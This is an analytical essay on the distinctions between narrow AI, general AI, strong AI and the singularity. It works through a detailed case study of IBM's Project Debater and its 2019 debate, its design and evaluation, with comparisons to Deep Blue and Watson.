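# Do debating machines foreshadow general AI and a singularity?

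## Narrow AI, general AI, strong AI and the singularity

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a letter or diagnosing an illness. The scientists who named the field, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, worked from the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. According to *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), progress towards such a machine proved elusive for decades, while machines built for a single task got much better.

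In 2019 IBM staged a live debate between a champion debater and its computer system Project Debater. Commentators asked whether a machine that could argue in public was an early sign of a machine with the full range of human abilities, a machine far beyond them, or a "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which technological change escapes human prediction or control. The answer depends a good deal on vocabulary, because writers on AI often use the term for one of these when they mean another.

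### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a few related tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a standard example because it could only play chess.

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system with the breadth of ability of a human mind. No machine is an agreed example, so the usual example is a person, such as an accountant who can also cook, learn some Portuguese before a holiday and work out why the car won't start. Researchers disagree about the exact definition and how to test for it, and those disagreements mattered a great deal when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026.

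Superintelligence, also hypothetical, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The statistician I. J. Good described an early example in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

These definitions involve two separate measures, breadth and level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Bergmann and Downie note that a machine with the abilities of an average human would be general without being superintelligent. In practice people conflate the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many who now talk about AGI mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*,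 an essay about a future war between two strong AIs, treats superintelligence, AGI and "strong AI" as names for one thing.

Language models make the line between narrow and general AI harder to draw. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers in current models. Developers first train it to predict text. The network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next in a passage, and a training program then slightly adjusts the numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. The developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. They then train the model further, using examples of instructions carried out well, and trial and reward, to make it more likely to give answers that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. ChatGPT runs on models of this kind.

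In Musser's account, Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word is a single task, as playing chess is, but a special one because doing it well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. Bergmann and Downie hold that a model such as GPT-4 stays limited to functions adjacent to predicting the next word and can't, for instance, also learn to drive a car. Their point about driving is fair, but the functions "adjacent" to predicting text cover a wide range of tasks, including drafting a contract, writing software and explaining a proof. So a modern language model is not narrow in the way Deep Blue was, though it doesn't follow that it has the breadth of a human mind.

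The ambition to build general AI is older than the term "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Some years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future weapons. Gubrud meant systems that could do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence.

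The origin of "narrow AI" is less clear. Bergmann and Downie credit Goertzel with the term, but Goertzel remembers the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil using it as the opposite of "strong AI". Goertzel disliked that pairing, partly because philosophers had already taken the word "strong".

### Weak and strong AI

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) introduced the terms "weak" and "strong" AI for two claims about computers and the mind. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program really is a mind. It literally understands and has other cognitive states, and the program explains how human beings do the same. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment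 now known as the Chinese Room.

Popular usage is quite different. TechTarget's *What is narrow AI (weak AI)?* is typical in treating "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI and "strong AI" as another name for AGI. In this usage, the terms describe how many things a system can do, not whether it has a mind.

The program Searle discussed shows how much the two usages differ. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written software that answered questions about simple stories set in restaurants. In one story, a man stormed out without paying because his hamburger arrived burned. The program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story never mentioned this. The system was extremely narrow, yet according to Searle, supporters of strong AI claimed that it literally understood the story. Schank's program was weak AI in the popular sense, but it was also the subject of a strong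 AI claim in Searle's sense.

A system could also be general without having a mind. Imagine that a company hires a remote employee who communicates only in writing. The employee keeps the accounts, negotiates with suppliers, learns an unfamiliar filing system in an afternoon and writes a decent speech for a colleague's retirement. The employee then turns out to be a program. It is general because of its breadth of ability, whether or not it has a mind. If Searle is right that running a program is never enough for understanding, it has understood none of its work. Some philosophers would reply that anything able to do all this must have a mind. They may be correct, but that claim needs a separate argument, because "general" describes only the breadth of a system's abilities.

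Even careful writers misstate Searle's definition of strong AI. Goertzel describes strong AI as the hypothesis that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as if it has one, but Searle's definition concerns what the right program is supposed to produce. Bergmann and Downie equate the term with consciousness, whereas Searle's definition refers to understanding and other cognitive states. They plausibly attribute the general confusion over these terms to people's tendency to assume that consciousness is either required for general intelligence or results from it. It is safer to use "weak" and "strong" for Searle's question about minds, and "narrow" and "general" for the breadth of a system's abilities.

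### Three meanings of "singularity"

The mathematician John von Neumann introduced the word "singularity" to this subject. In a 1950s conversation, which his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later paraphrased, he spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted later versions of the idea into three schools, one of which he belongs to.

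Kurzweil represents the accelerating-change view, which holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty will be badly wrong. A bolder form of the thesis adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so the arrival of important technologies can be roughly predicted. Kurzweil's date for the singularity is 2045, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning. He estimated that by the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world was already spending more than 10¹¹ dollars a year on computation, and at that price the same budget would buy 10⁸ such machines, or 10²⁵ computations per second, every year. Kurzweil combined such extrapolations with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to transform society.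 The date depends on both, but only the hardware extrapolation is based on a record of past prices, and the guess has no comparable evidence behind it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which prediction fails. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that technology would soon create intelligence greater than ours, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. At that point "our models must be discarded", because the beings driving events would be cleverer than the people trying to forecast them. Yudkowsky explains the reasoning with chess, where you would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. But a spectator who can't foresee a single move may still be confident that the machine will win, so a future shaped by superior minds could be unpredictable in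 its details and still fairly predictable in some of its outcomes.

Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an increasing pace. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed us at all such activities could design a better machine than we can, and its successor could do the same again. This loop, in which AI helps build its own more capable replacement, is called recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, in that it runs away only if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size.

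The match between people and ideas is not exact. Vinge quoted Good with approval and expected the same kind of runaway. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, lists both men as forecasting an intelligence explosion. Eden thinks all careful accounts share three elements: acceleration, a break in history, and superintelligence. This checklist is useful, though von Neumann may not fit it, since Vinge thought von Neumann was still talking about ordinary progress. Eden also allows that the superintelligence might be human, produced by people merging with their machines, which is the version Kurzweil favours.

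Yudkowsky usefully points out that the modest versions of the three ideas support one another, while the bold versions conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of machines cleverer than people. The forecast is unreliable if Vinge is right that nobody can predict that far ahead, or if Good is right that progress will depart from the curve because much faster minds will be doing the work.

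How much a debating machine matters also depends heavily on which of the three meanings is used. Someone who believes in accelerating change can count it as another example of a long trend. For Vinge's horizon, it matters if it brings greater-than-human intelligence closer. An intelligence explosion requires machines that are good at designing AI, so skill in debate is relevant only as far as it helps with that.

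### Ancestor, evidence or cause

A precursor of something can be its technical ancestor, evidence that it was near, or something that helped cause it. These often go together but don't have to, as the bicycle illustrates.

The bicycle was a technical ancestor of the motor car. Karl Benz's three-wheeler of 1886 had wire-spoked wheels, a steel-tube frame and a chain drive, all familiar to bicycle makers. The bicycle also helped cars spread in a separate way, because cyclists in Britain and the United States campaigned for better road surfaces, which later benefited motorists. The roads would have been just as smooth if Benz had used only carriage parts. But the bicycle was almost useless as evidence that cars were coming. To learn in 1880 that a light petrol engine was a few years away, one had to watch engine builders rather than cyclists.

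Ancestry is the easiest of the three to check in AI systems, because it depends only on whether a later system uses the earlier one's code, methods or data.

Evidence is harder, because an impressive performance can feel like evidence without being any. The test is whether the success was more likely in a world where general AI is near than in a world where it is far off. In terms of odds:

odds that it is near, after the success = odds before × (probability of the success if near ÷ probability of the success if far)

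Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that general AI is near, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a debating machine's success was twice as likely if general AI is near than if it is not, the odds become 1 to 2, or about 33%. If engineers could have achieved it just as easily either way, the observer should stay at 20%, however impressive the performance was.

One technology can hasten another by attracting money or talent or by provoking rivalry, even if the second uses none of the first's engineering. Vinge relied on a causal claim of this kind. He thought that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that laws against the next one would only ensure that somebody else achieved it first. If he was right, a narrow system could hasten general AI in this way by convincing investors or governments that they were in a race.

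Disruption does not require general AI. People have associated the two for as long as the term "general AI" has existed, and Gubrud warned in a 1997 paper of "disruption and chaos in the world system". But much of the upheaval in that paper comes from molecular manufacturing, a technology for assembling materials atom by atom, which is unrelated to breadth of intelligence. Vinge treated the automation of ever more skilled jobs as a symptom of the approaching singularity, but the tools he mentioned as already taking over low-level drudgery, symbolic mathematics programs and computer-aided design, were both narrow. Drawing software that replaces half of an office's draughtsmen is disruptive even though it can only draw.

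## IBM's Project Debater

IBM started work on Project Debater in 2012, the year after its Watson system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The company's researchers had been looking for a new challenge, and Noam Slonim, of IBM's Haifa laboratory, had proposed a machine that could debate a person. An early prototype was working by October 2013, according to Kelleher (2018), in *IBM’s Jeopardy-Winning AI Is Now Ready to Debate You*. IBM showed the system to the public in June 2018, in two short debates in San Francisco. Its best-known debate took place in the same city on 11 February 2019, against Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 World Universities Debating Championships and the European champion of 2012.

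The debate's motion was "We should subsidize preschool". Project Debater argued for it and Natarajan against. Both sides had 15 minutes to prepare, and then each gave two speeches of up to four minutes each and a two-minute summary. The machine had no internet connection.

Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) describe the whole design in *An autonomous debating system*, published in *Nature*. They stress that the preschool motion never appeared in the data they used to develop the system. However, Slonim (2021) explains in *Advances in Debating Technologies*, a set of tutorial slides from the IBM team, that they chose it from their test motions after judging which ones were likely to produce a meaningful debate. So the topic was new to the machine, but the team expected the debate to go reasonably well.

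### How the system built its speech

Project Debater has four modules. Argument mining and an "argument knowledge base" supply the material, a rebuttal module picks answers to the opponent, and a debate construction module turns the results into a speech.

Argument mining drew on about 400 million newspaper and journal articles, or some ten billion sentences. Long before any debate, IBM's software split the articles into sentences and indexed each one by its words, the people and organisations in it, and the Wikipedia concepts it referred to. Indexing by concept helps a search find sentences that use different words for the same thing, such as "physical discipline" when the search is for "physical punishment".

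Once the system had the motion, it searched the index for patterns that arguments tend to follow. One pattern was a word such as "study", then "that", then the topic, then a positive or negative word. A sentence reporting a study that preschool improves reading would fit. Neural networks then ranked the retrieved sentences by how likely they were to be relevant arguments. This is difficult because a sentence can be about the topic without supporting either side. In Slonim's example, the motion is that blood donation should be mandatory. A finding that donors have 88% less risk of heart attack and stroke supports the motion, but a finding that students give about 80% of the blood in one country supports neither side. To teach the networks the difference, people eventually labelled about 200,000 sentences by hand.

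The system also had to work out which side each argument supported. In "A study found no evidence that violent games caused aggression in minors", the words about games and aggression are negative, but the finding favors the games. A hand-written rule separated the finding from the phrase introducing it, here "A study found no evidence that", and reversed the classification when that phrase was a denial. In the 2019 version, two programs classified the tone of each piece of evidence, one using word lists and the other a neural network, and their results had to match. When set to classify 90% of the arguments, the system put about 95% of claims and 90% of evidence on the right side. That was a good score for the time, but in a debate each error means making an argument for the opponent.

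The argument knowledge base came from a remark by a debate champion who was advising the project. In 2016 he told Slonim that banning prostitution and banning alcohol were, for him, the same debate, and that he would use the same arguments with small changes. *Articles repérés par Hervé Le Crosnier* reproduces the *New Yorker* passage about this remark. The team defined about fifty recurring themes, such as black markets, technology, the environment and subsidies. For each theme, people wrote or edited claims for both sides, opening passages, quotations, jokes, examples and replies. A classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, then matched new motions to themes. The team labelled 689 motions by hand and found that 87% belonged to at least one theme.

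Preschool subsidies fit the subsidies theme well. MPR News (2019) transcribed a passage of the machine's speech that included questions about what its opponents wanted and whether they would prefer poor people begging on their doorsteps. The passage doesn't mention preschool and could be used against almost anyone who opposes a welfare programme, so it probably came from this store of prepared text.

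To prepare for rebuttal, the system listed claims that Natarajan might make, each with a reply, before he spoke. It drew the claims from opposing arguments in the newspapers, from the knowledge base and, where the motion matched, from iDebate, a website of arguments for and against common motions. When Natarajan spoke, Watson's speech recognition software turned his words into text, a neural network added punctuation, and other components compared the text with the listed claims. If they found a match, the system could quote the claim back and deliver the reply.

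The tutorial gives an example from a debate on telemedicine. The prepared claim is that remote care is worse than traditional care, and the reply is that comparative studies have found no link between telemedicine and how patients fare. If the opponent makes that claim, the machine gives an answer prepared before the opponent began, though it appears to have listened and thought. In the preschool debate, Natarajan called the subsidy a "politically motivated giveaway" to middle-class families (The Jakarta Post, 2019). The machine could answer that directly only if its list contained a similar claim. Otherwise it had to use stock replies to emotive words such as "harmful", or give more arguments for its own side.

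Finally, the debate construction module removed weak and repeated arguments, grouped the rest by meaning and gave each group a theme from Wikipedia, such as poverty. It used 62 rephrasing routines to make newspaper sentences sound better aloud, for instance by moving a quoted expert's name from the end of a sentence to the beginning. It then filled in a fixed template that began with a greeting and ended with closing words, and a speech synthesiser read out the result.

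People wrote Project Debater's jokes, which were also part of the template. "While I cannot experience poverty directly", the machine told the San Francisco audience, it had no complaints about its own standard of living. CGTN's *IBM Think 2019* (2019) reported the line, and Slonim's slides list it as a scripted comment for the theme of poverty. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM artificial intelligence system debates a human and loses* (2019) credited the machine with flashes of "very Homo sapiens humor".

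The table separates what the system learned from examples from what people wrote or set by hand.

| Module | Learned from examples | Written or set by people |
|---|---|---|
| Argument mining | Ranking of claims and evidence; part of the decision on which side an argument supports | Search patterns, word lists and rules for reading reports of studies |
| Knowledge base | Matching a motion to themes | About fifty themes and the text for each |
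| Rebuttal | Punctuation; much of the matching between the speech and the prepared claims | Replies from the knowledge base and iDebate |
| Debate construction | Measures of similarity and argument quality; parts of the synthetic voice | Speech template, rephrasing routines, greeting and scripted remarks |

Slonim and colleagues counted where the words in the system's speeches came from, across 78 motions. Mined arguments made up 41.8%, the knowledge base 27.0%, conventional canned text 17.6%, rebuttals 11.3%, and quotations of the opponent's claims 2.4%. The researchers emphasise that less than 18% was canned. But people also wrote or edited the text in the knowledge base, and canned text and the knowledge base together make up 44.6%. Journalists wrote most of the rest. The system was very good at finding, sorting and joining sentences, but it composed few of its own.

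### The vote in San Francisco

The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more support won. Beforehand, 79% favoured preschool subsidies and 13% opposed them. Afterwards, 62% were in favour and, as Synced (2019) reported, 30% were against. The 17-point shift gave Natarajan the win over the machine. According to Government Technology, the figures come from the 416 people who voted both times, out of an audience of about 800.

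Slonim and colleagues point out that the starting split made the contest uneven. A side can only gain people who don't already support it. Before the debate, 79% of the audience supported the machine's side and 13% supported Natarajan's, so the machine could gain at most 21 points and Natarajan could gain up to 87. He could have matched the machine's maximum gain by persuading about a quarter of the people who were undecided or opposed to his side.

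This limit explains why a large gain was impossible for the machine, but not why it lost ground. The split also mattered in another way, which the authors don't discuss. Suppose the two speakers were equally persuasive, so that every listener with an opinion had the same probability *p* of changing sides. The machine would lose 79*p* points and gain only 13*p*, simply because it had more supporters to lose:

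net loss = 79*p* − 13*p* = 66*p*

A loss of 17 points requires *p* to be about 0.26. If roughly a quarter of the people on each side had switched, two equally good debaters would have produced the actual result, 62% to 30%. That is a lot of switching for a debate of about 25 minutes, so Natarajan was probably the more persuasive speaker, but the vote is weak evidence of how much more persuasive.

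One side gained 17 points in the vote and the other gained none, but reporters read the result in different ways. VentureBeat (2019) called the debate a draw because 17% had moved on each side, which counted the same swing twice. The Los Angeles Times headline said the machine had lost "but barely", though nothing in the vote suggests the result was close.

Project Debater did better than Natarajan at informing the audience. Almost 60% said that it had enriched their knowledge of the subject more, against about 20% for Natarajan. A system with 400 million articles should do well on that measure, and iTnews' *IBM's Project Debater loses live debate to human champion* reports that Natarajan was struck by how much information it could form into an argument. But the audience could learn from its facts without being persuaded by its case.

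The votes of June 2018 are even weaker evidence, because the audiences were small. Noa Ovadia, a former Israeli national champion, argued against subsidising space exploration and won by moving a net two people among a few dozen, according to Open to Debate's *An IBM computer debates humans, and wins, in a new, nuanced competition*. The machine won the other debate, on telemedicine, against Dan Zafrir. The Irish Times reported one win each and noted that the machine had stumbled at many points.

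### The evaluation in *Nature*

Slonim and colleagues knew that a few live votes couldn't measure the system's quality, so they also tested it on 78 motions. They compared up to nine opening speeches for each motion. Project Debater produced one, and human experts gave two. The other six came from simpler methods:

- a program that summarises several documents at once
- GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, after further training on about 2,000 human debate speeches
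- a string of separate arguments that GPT-2 had generated
- a string of arguments from another argument search engine
- a string of arguments by human authors, available for only 23 motions
- a string of arguments that Project Debater had found and people had then checked.

Fifteen annotators recruited online read each speech without knowing its origin and rated whether it was a good opening speech for the topic, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Project Debater averaged about 4.1 and GPT-2 about 3.2. Project Debater also scored higher than strings of arguments that people had written or checked, which suggests that its structure and prepared framing helped. Human experts scored higher than Project Debater by a small but statistically significant margin.

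The full debate was harder to test because no other system could take part in one. For each motion, 20 annotators read three speeches: an opening by the machine, an opposing speech by a human expert, and a second machine speech meant to answer the expert. They rated their agreement that the first speaker was giving "a decent performance". The average rating was above the neutral 3 for 75 of the 78 motions and at least 4 for 50 (64%).

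This is good evidence that the preschool debate wasn't a lucky topic. It is weaker evidence about debating skill, as the authors largely acknowledge. The annotators read transcripts instead of hearing a live debate, and they never rated a human in the machine's place, so there is no human score to compare with the 64%. The only comparisons were with simple controls, such as a second speech from a different motion. The team had also recorded the human expert's speech as a reply to another human, so nobody was attacking the machine's own arguments, which is what a champion does best. And "decent" is a low standard for a system meant to debate champions.

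The researchers had used the same motions to track progress for years, so they might have gradually tuned the system to those motions. They tested it on 36 new motions and found that any such effect was small.

They also used the new motions to study the system's errors, and found small mistakes almost everywhere. An argument might support the wrong side, be off topic or make no sense outside the article it came from. In the worst speeches, one mistake affected the whole text. For a motion on increasing the use of artificial insemination, the system offered arguments about livestock. For a motion against subsidising athletes, it gave argument after argument about athletes' health problems and only partly addressed whether the state should pay them.

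The amount of material also mattered. The best group averaged 1,496 words across the three speeches for a motion, and the worst averaged 793. The system used only sentences that passed several strict tests, so it had little to say on subjects that newspapers rarely discussed. Preschool subsidies are close to the ideal subject because they are a familiar policy question that fits a prepared theme.

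Slonim's shorter set of slides, *Project Debater*, includes some funnier and more revealing failures. The team had a prepared sentence saying that people enjoy something, so we should fix it rather than eliminate it. This works for gambling, but the system could also insert "assisted suicide". Another component suggested alternatives to the topic under debate. It sensibly offered adoption as an alternative to surrogacy, but it also offered global cooling as an alternative to global warming and homicide as an alternative to suicide. A person would reject the bad suggestions at once because they know what the words refer to and what people want. The system had measures of how words and concepts are related, and by those measures homicide is closely related to suicide.

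### Composite AI and the "comfort zone"

Slonim and colleagues concluded from their work that debate is a "composite AI" task, meaning a broad human activity that needs many skills at the same time. A debater has to find evidence, judge it, listen, answer and organise a speech. The researchers contrasted this with narrow AI research, which usually takes on one well-defined task with a clear score. They divided debate into narrow tasks, built a component for each and coordinated the components. They thought it implausible that a single neural network could work "end to end", taking in the motion and the opponent's speech and producing a reply.

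Composite AI performs tasks that each require several skills. Driving a taxi, for example, requires vision, planning, steering and some knowledge of how other drivers behave. A machine that could drive a taxi but do nothing else would still be narrow AI rather than general AI, which can do many different tasks.

GPT-2, an end-to-end system trained on human debate speeches, lost clearly to the modular design, which supported the authors' doubts about a single network. But the test covered only one early language model and one speech per motion. It showed that the modular approach was better at the time, and couldn't show that a larger network would fail. By 2026, language models without any of IBM's debating modules were out-persuading expert debaters, so the conclusion in favor of modular design did not last.

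The authors' other conclusion was that debate lies outside the "comfort zone" of AI, the territory of chess, Go and *Jeopardy!* where machines had won their famous victories. They gave four reasons:

- **A clear winner.** A game has one, so a program can learn by playing repeatedly and reinforcing whatever leads to a win. Many debates have no agreed winner, and the preschool vote shows how hard it is to interpret one even with numbers.
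- **Defined moves.** A chess program can list the legal moves and estimate the value of each. Nobody can list every sentence that a debater might say next, or give each one an objective value.
- **Freedom to be obscure.** A program may win a game with a move that no human understands. A debater who baffles the audience is unlikely to get its votes.
- **Data.** Many of the famous systems relied on huge structured collections, such as records of complete human games. Nothing similar existed for debates. IBM had to hire ten debaters and record them, and it published 3,562 of the resulting speeches.

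These reasons explain well why IBM couldn't adapt Deep Blue, its chess computer, to argue about preschool. They are less convincing as support for the paper's further claim that substantial progress would need "novel paradigms". A program doesn't need an objective winner if it can learn from people's judgements. The IBM team was already doing this on a small scale, having collected ratings of about 30,000 arguments and trained a model to predict which ones people would find good. The shortage of structured debates is also less serious for a system that can learn from ordinary text, which is abundant. The need to be understood may even help a language model, because nearly all the text it learns from was written for human readers.

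### What IBM and the press made of it

IBM avoided the term "general AI". IBM Research's June 2018 announcement, *AI learns the art of debate*, described "broad AI" that learns across different disciplines and augments human intelligence, and called the system a big step towards "mastering language". It also said that debating AI must deal with the messy human world without "a pre-defined set of rules, as in a board game". That is a fair description of debate, where the choice of topics and arguments was far more open than in chess, but the system itself relied on many rules, from the search patterns to the speech template. Dario Gil, then IBM's vice president for AI, was more careful with Kelleher. He said "true reasoning" and answers "that we've never seen before" were on the horizon, beyond what the system could do.

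Some journalists mentioned the singularity, mostly to dismiss it. Futurism told readers to relax because "the singularity isn't happening quite yet". It correctly observed that the machine had strung together sentences from documents, that AI's abilities were specific to each task, and that general AI was still some way off. But it also compared the demonstration with self-awareness, which is separate from generality. After the 2019 debate, Scroll.in's *A human debate champion went up against IBM's Artificial Intelligence debater* joked that Natarajan had postponed AI's conquest of the world. The joke treats the debate as one round in a general contest between people and machines, which is roughly how IBM's publicity had presented its matches since Deep Blue.

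In The Conversation's *IBM's debating computer* (2018), Chris Reed, a computer scientist at the University of Dundee who studies argument, called the system a valuable step but said that AI was as far from out-debating people as Roman experiments with steam were from the industrial revolution. That gap was about seventeen centuries, but language models took only eight years to out-debate people. Reed was right about Project Debater, whose design had little prospect of beating champions, but he was wrong to judge how far the whole field had to go by this one system. In Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*, he called the engineering a "tour de force" and noted that the system's missteps showed how difficult debate is.

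### From the stage to office software

IBM soon moved the system from opposing debaters to assisting them. At the Cambridge Union in November 2019, two human teams debated whether AI would do more harm than good, and Project Debater gave an opening speech for each side. It built the speeches from arguments that the public had submitted online in the preceding weeks through an IBM tool called Speech by Crowd. Mitchell (2021), who studied the transcript and the submissions, notes that IBM presented the format as proof that the technology could support human argument instead of replacing it. Fortune (2019) reported that Natarajan took part again, this time on one of the human teams.

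In March 2020 IBM began adding parts of Project Debater to Watson, by then its brand of business software. *IBM's debating A.I. is added to Watson* (Kahn, 2020) lists better detection of positive and negative tone, including in idioms such as "a can of worms", and tools for finding clauses in contracts, summarising documents and grouping texts by subject. The accounting firm KPMG used the summaries to help clients claim tax relief on research. IBM also expected the grouping tool to help the French bank Crédit Mutuel, where many calls ended up in a "general inquiry" queue. An IBM manager said the tool could shrink that queue by 80%.

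By August 2021 IBM was offering twelve of the components as online services, free for non-commercial use. One of the newer tools, Key Point Analysis, reduced thousands of survey answers or reviews to a short list of points and counted how many people had made each. The tutorial describes this as a change from a "technology showcase" to a "business asset". None of these uses involved debating. They show that parts of a narrow system can be commercially useful, and that sorting a bank's telephone calls requires far less than general intelligence.

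### How general was it?

Project Debater covered a wide range of topics but did only one kind of task. It could speak about preschool, telemedicine or mass surveillance without any new training, which was a real advance on a machine that only played chess. But the team would have had to build new components before it could judge from a transcript who had argued better in the San Francisco debate, or explain preschool subsidies to a six-year-old.

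Building general AI this way, by adding components until they covered everything people do, would take a team of engineers for each new kind of task. Debate alone took about seven years, and the *Nature* paper has 53 authors. The range of human tasks has no obvious end, and people keep inventing new ones, so this method would always be behind. IBM's reuse of the parts gives the approach some support, but engineers had to choose and connect them for each new use, and the uses stayed close to the original work of finding, sorting and summarising text.

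Project Debater contributed little to the technology of later, more general systems. The history of one component suggests that the influence ran mainly from general systems to Project Debater. The early version of the component, which decided which side an argument supported, used hand-designed features and a few thousand examples. The 2019 version combined word lists and rules with a neural network. By 2021 the team had replaced it with BERT, a language model that Google had trained on general text, and only had to adapt it with examples of arguments. Project Debater had its clearest influence in its own field, where finding claims and finding evidence for a given motion became active areas of research.

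It is harder to rule out that Project Debater contributed to the development of larger language models. IBM claimed that the project had reached 100 million people, and publicity on that scale may have drawn some money or talent into AI. But no record connects the project with the decisions that led to those models.

The debate was very weak evidence that general AI was near. IBM had built the machine for this task, with hand-written text and a component for each step, and a large, patient team could have done that whether general AI was five years away or fifty. Because the debate was about equally likely in either case, an observer in 2019 had almost no reason to change their estimate. The GPT-2 speeches in the *Nature* evaluation were a better clue, although they scored much worse. They came from a model trained to predict ordinary text and then trained on about 2,000 debate speeches.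 It had no argument database or rebuttal module, yet annotators rated its speeches slightly above the middle of the scale.

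## Deep Blue, Watson, AlphaZero and AlphaFold

Before Project Debater, IBM had staged two famous contests between people and machines, with the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997 and the quiz-show system Watson in 2011. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, then built AlphaZero, which learned three board games by playing against itself, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. All four were narrow AI, but their methods differ in how useful they could be beyond the original task. That difference matters more to the question of general AI than how impressive each victory was.

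### Deep Blue's search

Deep Blue's two main parts were a search that looked ahead through possible moves and an evaluation function that scored each position the search reached. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

Suppose White is considering two moves. After the first, Black has two replies, leading to positions worth +3 and −9 to White. After the second, Black's replies lead to positions worth 0 and +1. Black will pick whichever reply is worse for White, so the first move is worth −9 and the second is worth 0, and White should play the second. This method is called minimax. A refinement, alpha-beta search, saves a lot of work. Once the program knows that the second move guarantees 0, it can abandon the first as soon as it finds the −9 reply, because Black's other options can't make that move better for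 White.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, attribute their machine's success to several things, including a chip built purely for chess search, a large number of processors working in parallel, and a complex evaluation function. Programs of this type usually score a position by adding up features such as the pieces on the board, the pawn structure and the safety of the king:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

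People chose the features, and they set the weights by a mixture of judgement and automatic tuning.

The search method was also useful outside chess. The best programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, used a similar one, and many techniques developed for alpha-beta search became standard in other kinds of search problem. But the chess chips and the evaluation function worked only for chess. Programmers had to choose new features for each game, and in Go, where they struggled to write a good evaluation function, programs stayed at the level of strong amateurs for years.

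In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He also expected machines, "in a visible future", to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Deep Blue fulfilled the chess prediction in 1997, thirty years late, but it could only play chess.

### Watson's move into medicine

Watson took a Jeopardy! clue and produced a short answer. It split the clue into keywords and phrases, searched a store of about 200 million pages for candidate answers, and ran many scoring programs on the evidence for each candidate. It then combined the scores into a confidence level, which determined whether it pressed the buzzer. Over two games it won $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, two of the show's greatest champions.

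Part of Watson's winning margin came from its speed on the buzzer, which had nothing to do with language or knowledge. Watson received an electronic signal when the buzzers opened and could respond in about eight milliseconds, while Jennings and Rutter had to react to a light or guess when it would come on.

Watson's best-known mistake came in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue described a city whose largest airport was named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest was named after a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson gave Toronto with 14% confidence and ranked Chicago second at 11%. Even a person who didn't know the answer would have named an American city, but Watson's software treated the category title as only weak evidence about the kind of answer required.

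IBM then applied Watson to medicine, especially cancer care. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began a pilot in 2013 and dropped it after spending more than $60 million. In 2022 IBM sold its Watson Health division, which had cost about $4 billion to develop, for roughly $1 billion.

IBM executives later blamed a lack of data, which had not been a problem for *Jeopardy!*. Decades of the show had left an archive of clues with agreed answers, so engineers could test every change and keep whatever raised the score. The answers were short, and most of them were in an encyclopedia. A cancer patient's records are long, inconsistent and incomplete. Doctors may disagree about the best treatment, and they find out only months later whether the one they chose worked, without learning what another would have done. Although both tasks involve answering questions from documents, the methods that made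 Watson good at *Jeopardy!* gave it little advantage in medicine.

### The first-step fallacy

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) uses both IBM machines as examples of a common error. She quotes descriptions of Deep Blue as "the first step of an AI revolution" and of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence", along with IBM's description of Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems".

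Mitchell's source for the Deep Blue phrase is a 2016 *New Scientist* article about a Go program, so it shows how a journalist remembered the reaction to Deep Blue nearly twenty years later. Her source for the GPT-3 phrase is dated 2019, the year before OpenAI released GPT-3, so the phrase was probably about an earlier model. Neither detail affects her main point, since people have certainly talked about AI in this way.

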